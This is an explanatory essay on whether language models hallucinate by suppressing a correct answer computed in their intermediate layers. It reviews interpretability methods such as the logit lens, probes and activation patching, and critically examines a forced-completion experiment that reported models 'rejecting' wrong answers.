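# Whether language models hallucinate by turning away from a correct internal answer

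## Three ways a model can get a fact wrong

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, predicting at each step what comes next. Training on a vast body of text leaves a good deal of factual information in the network, but also enables it to produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Some researchers also use the word for a summary that departs from its source text, even if the summary is true. Here, the word means a fluent, factually wrong answer that a model generates itself.

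The model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact, which is the obvious explanation. A stranger possibility is that it computes the right answer partway through and then outputs a different one. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes some work.

One example question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model answers "Blur".

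The training text may never have mentioned the gig, or may have mentioned it once without leaving a usable trace in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model then produces a plausible British band from the right period. This is an encoding failure. The term also covers a model that learned a false claim about the gig, since its weights don't contain the fact either.

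A model can also have a recall failure, where its weights hold the fact but the particular question doesn't bring it out. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can name the Boardwalk when the question starts from Oasis but can't name Oasis when the question starts from the Boardwalk.

The remaining possibility is late suppression. While the model processes this question, an investigator can read "Oasis" from its intermediate layers, but later layers suppress "Oasis" and the model outputs "Blur".

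People sometimes call factual errors a "retrieval gap", which blurs the first two of these cases. The term suggests that the model learned the fact but failed to recall it, when all anyone has observed is that the model didn't give the correct answer. That also happens when the model never learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues point out that accuracy scores have the same problem, because both errors are counted as wrong even though their remedies differ. An encoding failure calls for a larger model or better coverage in the training data, while a recall failure calls for changes in how the model uses what it already has.

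They separate the two by the model's behaviour. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a setting close to its training, such as when it sees the original Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it also answers questions about it across different wordings and in both directions. A recall failure occurs when a model encodes a fact but doesn't know it, even when it can reason at length before answering. Other researchers define knowledge differently. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction with a simpler test: if a model answers one phrasing of a question correctly and another incorrectly, it has memorised the fact, and the wrong answer has some other cause.

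Tests like these can show whether a model has stored a fact, but they can't distinguish recall failure from late suppression, because in both cases the weights contain the fact and the model still answers this prompt incorrectly. The two differ only in what happens between the question and the output.

### How a transformer arrives at its next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Colosseum", for example, takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama model (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Jiang and colleagues study has 4,096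 numbers in each vector, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron). Attention lets each position read information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP then works on each position separately. On the usual picture, attention would carry information about "Boardwalk" and "first gig" to the last position of the question, and MLPs would supply much of what the model associates with them, though this division of labour isn't strict.

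Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds to it:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the hidden state after layer l, aₗ is the output of that layer's attention and mₗ is the output of its MLP. Following the sum back to the start gives, for a model with n layers,

xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where x₀ is the vector for the input token itself. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers exchange information by writing to it and reading from it.

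The last part of the model is the output layer, also called the unembedding. It holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and it scores each token by multiplying that token's vector with the final hidden state, number by number, and adding up the products. The model then turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the input, and runs again to get the next one. For the Boardwalk question, the hidden state that matters is the one at the last position of the prompt, because the model uses it to predict the first token of its answer.

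Since the final hidden state is a sum, the score of "Oasis" is a sum too, and every attention block and MLP adds a positive or negative amount to it. (The model also rescales the vector before scoring it, but that changes all the scores together and can be ignored for now.) Suppose that in a 32-layer model, the contributions up to layer 20 add up to 9 for "Oasis" and 6 for "Blur". If the model stopped there, it would correctly answer "Oasis". If the last twelve layers then contribute −5 to "Oasis" and +1 to "Blur", the totals are 4 and 7, and the model prints "Blur".

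The transformer architecture allows late suppression. Transformers have no delete operation, but Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists only until another layer actively removes it, by adding its negative. They also suggest that, because the stream has limited room, some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and some MLP neurons may clear out what earlier layers no longer need. So a late layer that subtracts something from the "Oasis" direction may be freeing up room. Its negative contribution doesn't by itself show that the network was determining who played at the Boardwalk.

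### Instruments for reading and changing a hidden state

The imagined scores at layer 20 came from applying the model's output layer early, to an intermediate hidden state. This is a real method called the logit lens, and it shows which tokens score highest at that layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the logit lens sets the updates of all later layers to zero. If it ranks "Oasis" first at layer 20, the model would have produced "Oasis" had that state gone straight to the output.

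But the model passes the state at layer 20 to layer 21, not straight to the output layer, so the state may not use the coordinates the output layer needs. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. They also find that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens more than the model's real output does, and that on some models it mostly returns the input token. They therefore warn against treating a sequence of lens readings as a belief being updated by evidence. A drop in the reading for "Oasis" from one layer to the next could be a change in format. A low reading throughout could mean that the answer is there in a form the lens can't decode. And since the lens reads single tokens, it can show at best the first fragment of an answer that spans several.

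The tuned lens is meant to fix the problem of coordinates. For each layer it learns a correction, a matrix Aₗ and an offset bₗ, and feeds Aₗxₗ + bₗ to the output layer in place of xₗ. Training adjusts the correction until the decoded probabilities match the model's own final probabilities as closely as possible over a large sample of ordinary text. It uses no information about which answers are true. This makes the lens good at predicting what the model will output, which is slightly different from recording what the model has computed so far. If a hidden state already contains signs that "Blur" is coming, training encourages the lens to show "Blur" early. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that the learned corrections can hide intermediate steps.

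*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces a newer variant, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the hidden state would affect, on average over many texts, the tokens the model produces now or later. It too corrects for shifting coordinates. The paper reports that in the last few layers, the readings shift to the token the model is about to produce. Intermediate content fades there on right answers as well as wrong ones, so its fading alone isn't evidence of suppression.

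A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, that researchers train on labelled examples to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. It doesn't name an answer, so a truth probe might separate the model's correct answers from its wrong ones without containing the word "Oasis". High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts the label, but the probe may be relying on something correlated with the property, such as how common the words are. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

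These instruments read a state without changing it, so an investigator may recover information that the network doesn't use. Barez and colleagues mention leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Seeing "Oasis" at layer 20 is therefore a reason to run an experiment. The instruments can also miss information the model does rely on, because, as Lincroft and colleagues note, it may never appear as a top-ranked token.

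The experiment is usually activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter saves the hidden state at one layer and position during the first prompt, then substitutes it at the same place during the second. If the model now completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", the saved state was enough to change the answer.

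*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising, which copies internal states from a run that works into one that fails, from noising, which copies them the other way. Denoising shows which states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows which are necessary to maintain it. A component can pass one test and fail the other, for example when two components do the same job and either one is enough.

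Patching can also mislead when researchers copy only a hidden state's component along a single direction, as they often do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this direction may combine two unrelated ones. The hidden states of the two runs differ along the first, but later layers don't use it. The second can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the combined direction lets the difference in the first activate the second, which changes the output even though the model does not itself use the combined direction to carry the information.

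In ablation, a blunter method, the investigator sets a component's output to zero or to its average value and checks how the answer changes. A large change suggests that the component mattered, but no change is only weak evidence that it didn't, since another component may have compensated. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice because later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a kind of constant, so removing it can disrupt processing unrelated to the question. A finer version removes only one direction from the hidden state x. If w is the direction a probe has found, replacing x with x − (x·w / w·w) w removes the part of x that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged.

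### What must be true before "turning away" is the right description

With these instruments one can say fairly precisely what the claim about "Blur" would have to involve. There are four conditions.

1. The model's weights hold the fact.
2. The model reached the answer on this very prompt.
3. Later computation lowered it.
4. Undoing that computation restores it.

Evidence that the model stored the answer has to come from other prompts, such as the original passage or a reworded question, even when a lens shows "Oasis" partway through the network. Oasis is a famous British band and would be a fair guess for any question about early gigs in British clubs, so the model may have switched from one guess to another without turning away from a stored answer.

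Correct answers to those other prompts don't support the second condition, because recall failure predicts them too. Showing that the model reached the answer this time requires finding it in the hidden states of the run that went wrong. The evidence is strong if "Oasis" ranks first among 32,000 tokens, and much weaker if it only makes the top hundred. Searching all 32 layers and reporting the best one also weakens the evidence, because "Oasis" then has 32 chances to rank highly. A sensible control is to run the same lens on similar questions whose answer is some other band, and see how often "Oasis" turns up there.

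Lowering is easy to misread because probabilities have to add up to one, so a token's probability can fall just because another token's score rose. In the imagined model, "Oasis" scores 9 and "Blur" scores 6 at layer 20. If these are the only two candidates, "Oasis" has about 95% of the probability. If later layers then raise "Blur" to 11 and leave "Oasis" at 9, the share for "Oasis" drops to about 12%. On a plot this looks like a collapse, but no layer has lowered the score for "Oasis". In the earlier version of the example, the last twelve layers did subtract from "Oasis". The two tokens' shares of the probability aren't enough to tell these cases apart. It helps to also compare "Oasis" with the rest of the vocabulary and to look at what each late layer contributes.

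The last condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires an intervention on the suppressing layers alone. An investigator can leave the run that produced "Blur" unchanged up to layer 20, ablate or replace what the suspected layers write after that, and see whether the "Oasis" that was already there now reaches the output. Copying a late hidden state into this run from a rewording that gets "Oasis" can also change the answer to "Oasis", which is easy to mistake for restoring a suppressed answer. But the copied state brings the answer with it, so the same patch would also work in a plain recall failure, where the original prompt never produced the answer at all.

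Even then, we would want to test the same intervention on other questions, because late layers presumably correct many poor early guesses. If disabling them restores "Oasis" here but makes a number of correct answers wrong on other questions, the intervention has revealed an early guess that happened to be right this time.

### Rotation, literal and otherwise

A vector has a length and a direction, and rotating it changes the direction but not the length. Any update to a hidden state that doesn't lie exactly along the existing vector turns it a little, so hidden states in an ordinary transformer rotate from one layer to the next on every token, whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

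The effect of turning the hidden state depends on the direction of the turn. In a simplified example, the hidden state is three numbers, where the first counts towards "Oasis", the second towards "Blur" and the third towards neither. It starts at (3, 1, 0), so "Oasis" leads. Adding (−2, 2, 0) gives (1, 3, 0), which has the same length but is turned by about 53 degrees, and "Blur" now leads. Adding (0, 0, 4) to the original vector instead gives (3, 1, 4), which is longer and turned by almost the same angle, about 52 degrees, but "Oasis" still leads "Blur" by the same amount as at the start.

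Angles have no fixed meaning in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A hidden state's effect depends on how it lies relative to the directions that later layers and the output layer read.

"The model knew and turned away" is a much larger claim than any of this. It requires all four conditions, and a measured angle is relevant to the third at most. "Turning" has yet another meaning in comparisons between two runs of a model, where vectors from the two runs can point in different directions without either having turned from anything. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) uses "rotation" in this sense. Its two displacement vectors, one from a run with a correct answer token appended to the question and one from a run with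 an incorrect token, have about the same length but point in different directions.

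## The forced-answer experiment behind the rotation claim

To obtain these two vectors, Marín wrote 300 questions by hand and gave each one a correct and an incorrect answer. He appended the two answers in separate runs and recorded the hidden states at every layer, so he didn't have to wait for a model to make a mistake. He calls this method forced-completion probing. A forced answer is an answer token that the experimenter supplies, whether right or wrong.

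The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered four models. The July 2026 revision covers seven, with 1 billion to 13 billion weights each, and the figures below come from that revision. The models didn't generate the incorrect answers used in the experiment, and Marín makes no claim in the revision about errors that models produce on their own. MLOps Community's *Hallucinations in LLMs Are Not a Bug in the Data* (2026), which retells the experiment for a wider audience, nevertheless describes the runs with an incorrect answer as hallucinations.

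### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

The questions come from financial compliance, medical protocols and transport regulation, 100 from each. Marín also sorted them into three categories that cut across these domains.

The largest category, with 182 questions, is "deep constraint". The correct answer depends on a rule that the model has to know, while a surface detail of the question suggests the wrong answer. In one medical example, a patient on warfarin has to choose between aspirin and acetaminophen for a mild headache. Aspirin is a standard headache remedy, but taking it with warfarin increases the risk of bleeding, so acetaminophen is correct. In a transport example, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there, so driving is correct. In a financial example, a retired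 68-year-old is choosing between high-yield bonds at 8% and treasury bonds at 4%. Treasury bonds are correct because high-yield bonds carry a risk of default that doesn't suit a retiree.

In the 66 control questions, the surface cue and the rule lead to the same answer. For instance, distance is the right basis for choosing in some of the transport questions in this group. The remaining 52 are neutral questions, where telling the correct answer from the incorrect one takes no specialist reasoning. They serve as a check, because a measurement that reflects how a model handles professional rules should show little on them. Marín wrote and labelled all 300 questions alone, and the revision lists a second look at 50 of the labels as planned work.

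Unlike the question about the Boardwalk club, these three examples state both options, so the model chooses between them and doesn't need to recall a name. The bond question also asks more for a judgement about what suits a client than for a fact the model might have stored.

### Three passes through the model

Suppose the question is which number to dial for an ambulance in the United States. The correct answer is 911. The incorrect answer is 999, a plausible mistake because it is the British emergency number. The model processes the question three times, once alone, once with "911" appended, and once with "999" appended.

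At each layer l, Marín records the hidden state at the position of the appended token, written h⁺ for the run with the correct answer and h⁻ for the run with the incorrect one. The pass with the question alone supplies a baseline, h^q. That pass has no appended token, so the baseline has to come from a token of the question, presumably the last.

The question is identical in all three passes, and tokens in a transformer can't attend to later ones, so any difference between h⁺ and h⁻ must come from the appended token and how the model processes it. Marín chose incorrect answers that make sense in context, because an arbitrary word might produce a difference just because it was out of place.

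At the position of "999", the model already has "999" as input and is predicting what comes next, perhaps a full stop. Its own answer would have come from the hidden state one position earlier.

Each answer also has to be a single token, so that the two runs have the same length and there is one obvious place to read. The ambulance question would fail this condition in several of the models, because they split numbers into single digits. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, list Llama 2 and Mistral among the models that do this. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports the same for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, whereas Llama 3.1 puts several digits into one token. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts one token for the number 100 in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral, which adds a token for the leading space.

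So "911" would be one token in the newer Llama models and at least three in LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma 2. An experimenter who read the hidden state at the first digit would find no difference between the two runs at any layer, because both numbers start with 9. At the last digit, the experimenter would be comparing a "1" with a "9" that follow different digits.

Something like this happened with Qwen2 1.5B, one of the seven models. Its tokenizer splits several of the financial and medical answers, so the recorded states came from the wrong position and the measurements stayed flat across all layers. The paper's first version concluded from the flat profile that the pattern appears only in models above some minimum size, but the revision withdraws that conclusion. That leaves six models with usable results.

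### Five measurements at every layer

The simplest measurement compares the two hidden states directly. Marín calls it trajectory similarity:

τ(l) = cos(h⁺, h⁻)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It isn't very sensitive here, because both states follow the same question and may have a lot in common. For example, two states of length 100 whose tips are 8 apart still have a cosine of about 0.997.

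To make the difference easier to see, Marín subtracts the baseline from each state, which gives two displacement vectors:

d⁺ = h⁺ − h^q and d⁻ = h⁻ − h^q

He then measures the angle between them, as cos(d⁺, d⁻), and compares their lengths with the norm ratio

η(l) = ‖d⁺‖ / ‖d⁻‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A ratio of 1 means that appending the correct answer moved the state exactly as far from the baseline as appending the incorrect answer did.

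The third measurement comes from a probe. For each layer, Marín trains a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the hidden state's values into a probability, to tell whether the state came from a correct or an incorrect run. He uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Random guessing would be right half the time.

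The fourth is the commitment ratio, κ, which comes from the logit lens. If s⁺ is the lens's score for the correct token and s⁻ its score for the incorrect one,

κ(l) = exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

The second form shows that κ depends only on the gap between the two tokens' scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal. Because other tokens' scores don't affect κ, it can be 0.9 even at a layer where the lens gives both tokens a negligible probability and ranks a third token first.

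Finally, Marín marked the words that carry the constraint, such as "warfarin" in the headache question, and measured the share of attention that goes to them from the appended token's position. α(l) is this share averaged over the attention heads in layer l.

Marín also tried activation patching, and in the two models where the patch worked properly, no single layer reliably restored the correct token.

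### Equal lengths, different directions

A small calculation shows what the paper's "rotation" amounts to. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the lengths of the two displacement vectors and θ is the angle between them, the distance between their tips is given by

‖d⁺ − d⁻‖² = (r⁺ − r⁻)² + 2 r⁺ r⁻ (1 − cos θ)

Suppose that at some middle layer both vectors have length 10 and their cosine is 0.68, an angle of about 47 degrees. The first term is zero and the second is 2 × 10 × 10 × (1 − 0.68) = 64, so the tips are 8 apart. If the vectors instead pointed in the same direction but one was 2% longer, 10.2 against 10, the second term would be zero and the tips would be only 0.2 apart. With numbers like these, nearly all of the difference between the correct and incorrect runs is in direction.

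The distance between the two hidden states is also 8, whatever baseline Marín subtracted, because the baseline cancels out and d⁺ − d⁻ equals h⁺ − h⁻. But the angle depends on the baseline. If the baseline were 20 away from both states, the angle would be about 23 degrees. The 47-degree angle therefore partly reflects where the question-only state lies.

Appending either answer moves the state in mostly the same direction. Each vector in the example is the sum of a shared part of length 9.2 and a part of length 4 that points in opposite directions in the two runs.

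In the six usable models, the mean cosine between the displacement vectors falls from 1.00 before the first layer to between 0.65 and 0.80 at intermediate depth, or angles of about 49 and 37 degrees. The vectors then partly realign towards the final layer. Marín reports the norm ratio a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network and at the end. The mean ratio is between 0.99 and 1.03 except at the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, where it is 1.055. He calls the pattern "isometric divergence", where "isometric" means "of equal length".

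These are means over 300 questions, so a question where the correct answer moved the state farther can offset one where the incorrect answer did. The ratios for single questions have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.07 a quarter of the way through the networks, and 0.08 to 0.22 at the final layer. The largest is again Gemma 2 2B's, where lengths of 12.2 and 10 would not be unusual. With those lengths and a cosine of 0.68, the difference in length would contribute about 5 to the squared distance and the angle about 78. Direction therefore matters more than length for single questions too, but the lengths match almost perfectly only on average, as the revision acknowledges.

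The starting value of 1.00 is puzzling. Before the first layer, a hidden state is the vector for the token at that position. "Drive" and "Walk" have different vectors, so their displacements should already differ. If the vectors for the two answers and the last token of the question were equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine would start at 0.5.

One would expect a cosine of 1.00 from a position that holds the same token in both runs. The starting values of the other measurements also fit this, with κ at 0.50 and the probes at chance. One possible explanation is that the recorded position wasn't always that of a single answer word. The example answers in the paper's appendix are one or two sentences long, including reasons, and all end in a full stop. If some of the states came from that full stop, the model had already read a whole argument for the right or wrong answer.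 This is a guess from the published numbers, but it is worth checking against the code before anyone relies on the exact values.

### How far the commitment ratio falls

In correct runs, κ rises with depth. Its final value is between 0.76 and 0.79 in LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and across all six models it ranges from 0.72 in StableLM-2 1.6B to 0.93 in Gemma 2 2B. In the three largest models, κ stays higher throughout for the deep-constraint questions than for the control questions, even though only the deep-constraint questions have a misleading cue.

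κ falls in incorrect runs. The table gives the lowest mean it reaches at any layer, along with the probe and attention results, which the next part discusses.

| Model | Layers | Lowest mean κ, incorrect runs | Odds for the incorrect token | Peak probe accuracy | Attention to constraint words, correct / incorrect runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 0.08 | 11.5 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.62 / 0.46 |
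| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0.08 | 11.5 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.13 | 6.7 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.08 | 11.5 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.63 / 0.42 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 24 | 0.32 | 2.1 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.42 |

The odds in favor of the incorrect token are (1 − κ)/κ. At κ = 0.08, the logit lens gives the incorrect token 11.5 times the probability of the correct one (0.92/0.08) and a score about 2.4 higher.

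Size doesn't explain the differences between models very well. Gemma 2 2B falls as low as LLaMA-2 13B, which has more than six times as many weights, and StableLM-2 1.6B stays above the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Marín suspects that architectural details matter, such as the way Gemma 2 alternates between local and global attention, but six models from four families are too few to separate the effects of architecture and size.

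The fall is statistically significant. Marín tested the mean against 0.5 at the layer where it was lowest in each model, and MLOps Community gives p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, so chance variation around 0.5 would almost never produce such a result. Choosing the lowest layer biases the test towards a low value, but p-values this small would remain significant after correcting for that.

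The 0.08 and the 0.77 that LLaMA-2 13B reaches in correct runs come from different layers, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is firmer about wrong answers than about right ones. The 0.77 comes from the final layer. The 0.08 comes from the layer where κ is lowest, 85% of the way through the model, and κ recovers somewhat after that.

The odds are also calculated from the average κ, and those for single questions may be quite different. For example, nine questions with a κ of 0.01 and one with a κ of 0.71 also average 0.08, but the lens would favour the correct answer on the tenth.

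The neutral questions make up 52 of the 300. If κ had stayed at 0.5 on them, they alone would have contributed 52 × 0.5 / 300, or about 0.087, to the overall mean. So in the three models whose mean reached 0.08, κ must have fallen below 0.5 on the neutral questions too, and far below unless it was almost exactly zero on all the others. Whatever lowers κ in these runs also affects questions that involve no specialist rule.

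### Attention and probes

In correct runs, 60% to 65% of the attention from the recorded position goes to the words that Marín marked as carrying the constraint, compared with 42% to 46% in incorrect runs. After a correction for testing many layers at once, the gap is statistically significant at most layers of all six models, including 39 layers in LLaMA-2 13B and 15 in the much shallower Llama 3.2 1B.

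The published examples also conflict with the method's description of the marked words. According to the method, these words are in the question, but of the five marked for the bond question ("retired", "default", "risk", "inappropriate" and "retiree"), only "retired" appears there. The other four come from the sentence that justifies the correct answer. If the model read only a single appended token, it couldn't have attended to those four words because they weren't in its input. If it read the full sentences, a correct run would contain more of the marked words than an incorrect run, and would show more attention to them for that reason alone.

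Probe accuracy rises from chance to a peak of 0.74 to 0.85 between 21% and 52% of the way through the network, then declines by 0.07 to 0.12 towards the final layer. In LLaMA-2 13B, the peak comes 35% of the way through, long before κ reaches its lowest point. The differences between models are less certain than the rise in accuracy, because most of the peaks lie within 0.07 of each other and each has a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.09. The probes also have only 600 hidden states to learn from at each layer, two per question, while a probe on LLaMA-2 13B has 5,120 weights to fit.

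Marín then trained probes on one domain and tested them on another. The probes transferred well between finance and medicine, with accuracies of 0.80 to 0.96. When transport was one of the two domains, accuracy ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.74. All six models showed the same pattern.

He connects it with the training text, in which financial and medical topics may occur together more often than either does with transport. A simpler explanation may be that the correct answer tends to be the cautious one in both domains, since the deep-constraint questions in finance are about unsuitable investments and forbidden borrowing, and those in medicine are about drug interactions and contraindications. A probe that had learned to recognise caution would do well on both, but it would be of little use on a transport question such as whether to drive to a car wash.

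## What forced answers can and cannot show about hallucination

Marín's account of this experiment changed twice between February and July 2026. In the first version of the paper, he wrote that a model "actively suppresses the correct answer" when it receives a wrong one. He then presented this as an explanation of hallucination in a popular article, and took most of it back in the July revision of the paper.

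The article that MLOps Community posted on 5 May 2026 had already appeared on Towards Data Science on 16 March under Marín's own byline, so the boldest reading of the experiment comes from the person who ran it. He calls the incorrect runs hallucinations and writes that "the model knew where the right answer was" and went somewhere else. He also calls the fall in κ, the correct token's share of the pair's probability, a decision.

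In the revision, Marín limits his claims to forced answers, describes the findings as observational and leaves the mechanism open. Some of the old wording remains, including "reject" in the title and a column of "suppression depths", which are 0.5 minus the lowest κ. He still thinks the results are directly relevant to hallucination, because the pattern appears before the model commits to a token. That seems inconsistent with the method, since in a forced run the experimenter has already picked the token.

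### The argument, step by step

The article's argument has four steps:

1. An incorrect run shows what happens inside a model when it hallucinates.
2. κ falls below 0.5 in these runs, so the network is pushing the correct answer down.
3. A network can push down only an answer that it has stored.
4. κ starts at the same value in both kinds of run, so the model was heading for the correct answer before it turned.

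If all four held, it would be fair to say that the model knew the answer and turned away from it.

The first step already fails because Marín chooses the model's answer in the incorrect run. Normally, a model makes its error at the last token of the question, when it picks "aspirin" over "acetaminophen" for the patient on warfarin. In the incorrect run, even a model that would have answered "acetaminophen" has to process "aspirin", and Marín averages its hidden states with those of a model that would have got the question wrong. Marín doesn't report how many of the 300 questions each model answers correctly by itself.

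Studying a model's errors requires letting the model make them. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) does this by repeatedly sampling Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to each of 61 prompts, without supplying the answer. The model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly from the same input.

Forced answers reproduce one real situation, the moment just after a mistake. A transformer's hidden states depend only on the tokens in its input, so a wrong answer such as "aspirin" has the same effect whether the model or the experimenter wrote it. Forced answers can therefore show how a model continues from a wrong answer, and whether its hidden states still contain a sign that the answer is wrong. They can't show why the model would have chosen that answer, because it makes that choice one position earlier.

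### Suppressing the right answer or following the given one

The second step treats a low κ as a sign of suppression, but the wrong token is already in the input. A preference for that token may mean only that the hidden state encodes the input token at its own position, or that the model favors output consistent with the text it was given. Either case can be called conformity.

The direction of the effect doesn't fit the paper's title. If the network rejected wrong answers, the logit lens should favour the correct token after a wrong one, with κ above 0.5. Instead, the lens favours the wrong token by as much as 11.5 to 1.

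Correct runs show much the same preference for the appended token as incorrect runs. In the first version of the paper, κ in correct runs was between 0.77 and 0.90 about 80% of the way through the network, so the appended token had 77% to 90% of the pair's probability. In incorrect runs, κ fell as low as 0.08, so the appended token had up to 92%. These figures come from different layers, but the revision allows a comparison at a single layer for Gemma 2 2B, whose κ is lowest at the final layer. There the appended token has 93% of the pair's probability in correct runs and 92% in incorrect runs.

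A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let a be the network's pull towards the correct token whichever answer Marín appended, and b its pull towards the appended token whether or not it is correct. The gap between the lens's scores for the correct and incorrect tokens is then

correct run: s⁺ − s⁻ = a + b

incorrect run: s⁺ − s⁻ = a − b

For Gemma 2, a κ of 0.93 corresponds to a gap of 2.59, and a κ of 0.08 to a gap of −2.44. Solving the two equations gives b ≈ 2.51 and a ≈ 0.07. This estimate is rough because the inputs are averages over 300 questions, but it implies that the gap depends almost entirely on which token Marín appended and hardly at all on which one is true.

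That doesn't refute suppression. Suppose the network also pushes the correct token down by some amount c in incorrect runs, so that the second gap is a − b − c. Two readings can't determine three unknowns, so many sets of values fit. One is a = 1, b = 1.59 and c = 1.85, which describes a network in which something overrides a real preference for the correct token.

The first version's definition counts any κ clearly below 0.5 as suppression. Pure conformity also meets this definition, because κ falls whenever the appended wrong token's score rises.

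### How strongly models follow their input

No other group appears to have repeated Marín's experiment, but several have measured how models respond to text in their input. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) placed a short context before a factual prompt and recorded how the scores changed. When the context is "Japan is in Asia", a model gives a higher probability to "Asia" as the continent Greece is in. A single random word has a similar effect, so putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes raises the score for "Promotion".

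They call this contextual entrainment and found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, including LLaMA-2 13B, which Marín also uses. Words that normally have a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 can become 10 to 100 times as likely. If two tokens are equally likely at first and one becomes ten times as likely, κ is 1/11, or about 0.09.

The match with Marín's 0.08 is only suggestive, because Niu and colleagues put the extra text before the question and measured the model's final output, while Marín put it after the question and read intermediate layers. Both options also appear in the questions he prints, so both tokens would get some boost even before he added the extra text.

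Two other results from the same experiments make suppression harder to establish. False contexts have a stronger effect than true ones, so "Japan is in Africa" raises the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raises that of "Asia". Wrong answers might therefore gain more from context than right ones, without any separate mechanism that suppresses the right answer. In all but one of the models, an irrelevant or random context also slightly lowers the correct token's score, so a small drop in that score wouldn't show that the network was suppressing the correct answer in particular.

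Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to a forced wrong answer. They put "Tokyo is part of France" before the question of which country Tokyo is in, and compared that sentence's average log-probability per token as a response with and without the added context. Across 26 models, they found that putting a sentence in the prompt makes it more likely as a response, even when it is false.

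The effect shrinks as models grow, but κ falls further in Llama 3.2 3B than in Llama 3.2 1B, which is a difficulty for the conformity reading. However, Liu and Chu also found that the context's effect on responses it doesn't contain grows with model size. Because κ depends on both tokens, the two trends together could make its fall either larger or smaller in bigger models.

Arithmetic provides a behavioural parallel. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models maths problems together with correct step-by-step working that ended in a wrong answer line. Despite the correct working, models with 3 to 7 billion weights gave the wrong answer from the last line in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

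Most of Marín's models, which have 1 to 13 billion weights, are in the range where this tendency is strong. A forced-answer test on a 32-billion-weight model would help show what κ reflects. If it reflects the tendency that Garcia measured, κ should come back up in incorrect runs, but if larger models suppress correct answers more strongly, κ should stay low.

### Marín's reply

Marín addresses conformity in the revision. He argues that because both answers are plausible in context, κ would be near 0.5 in both runs if the model treated them as equally valid. κ falls far below that, so he finds the result hard to explain by neutral context-following alone.

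A model can be neutral between two answers before it reads one of them and still favour whichever one it then reads. κ stays near 0.5 only if appending the answer leaves the gap between the scores unchanged, which in the equations above means b = 0, so the model isn't following the context at all. A neutral model that does follow the context has a = 0 and a large b, and its κ is as far above 0.5 in correct runs as it is below 0.5 in incorrect ones. Matching the two answers for plausibility should make the runs symmetrical, so only departures from symmetry need a further explanation.

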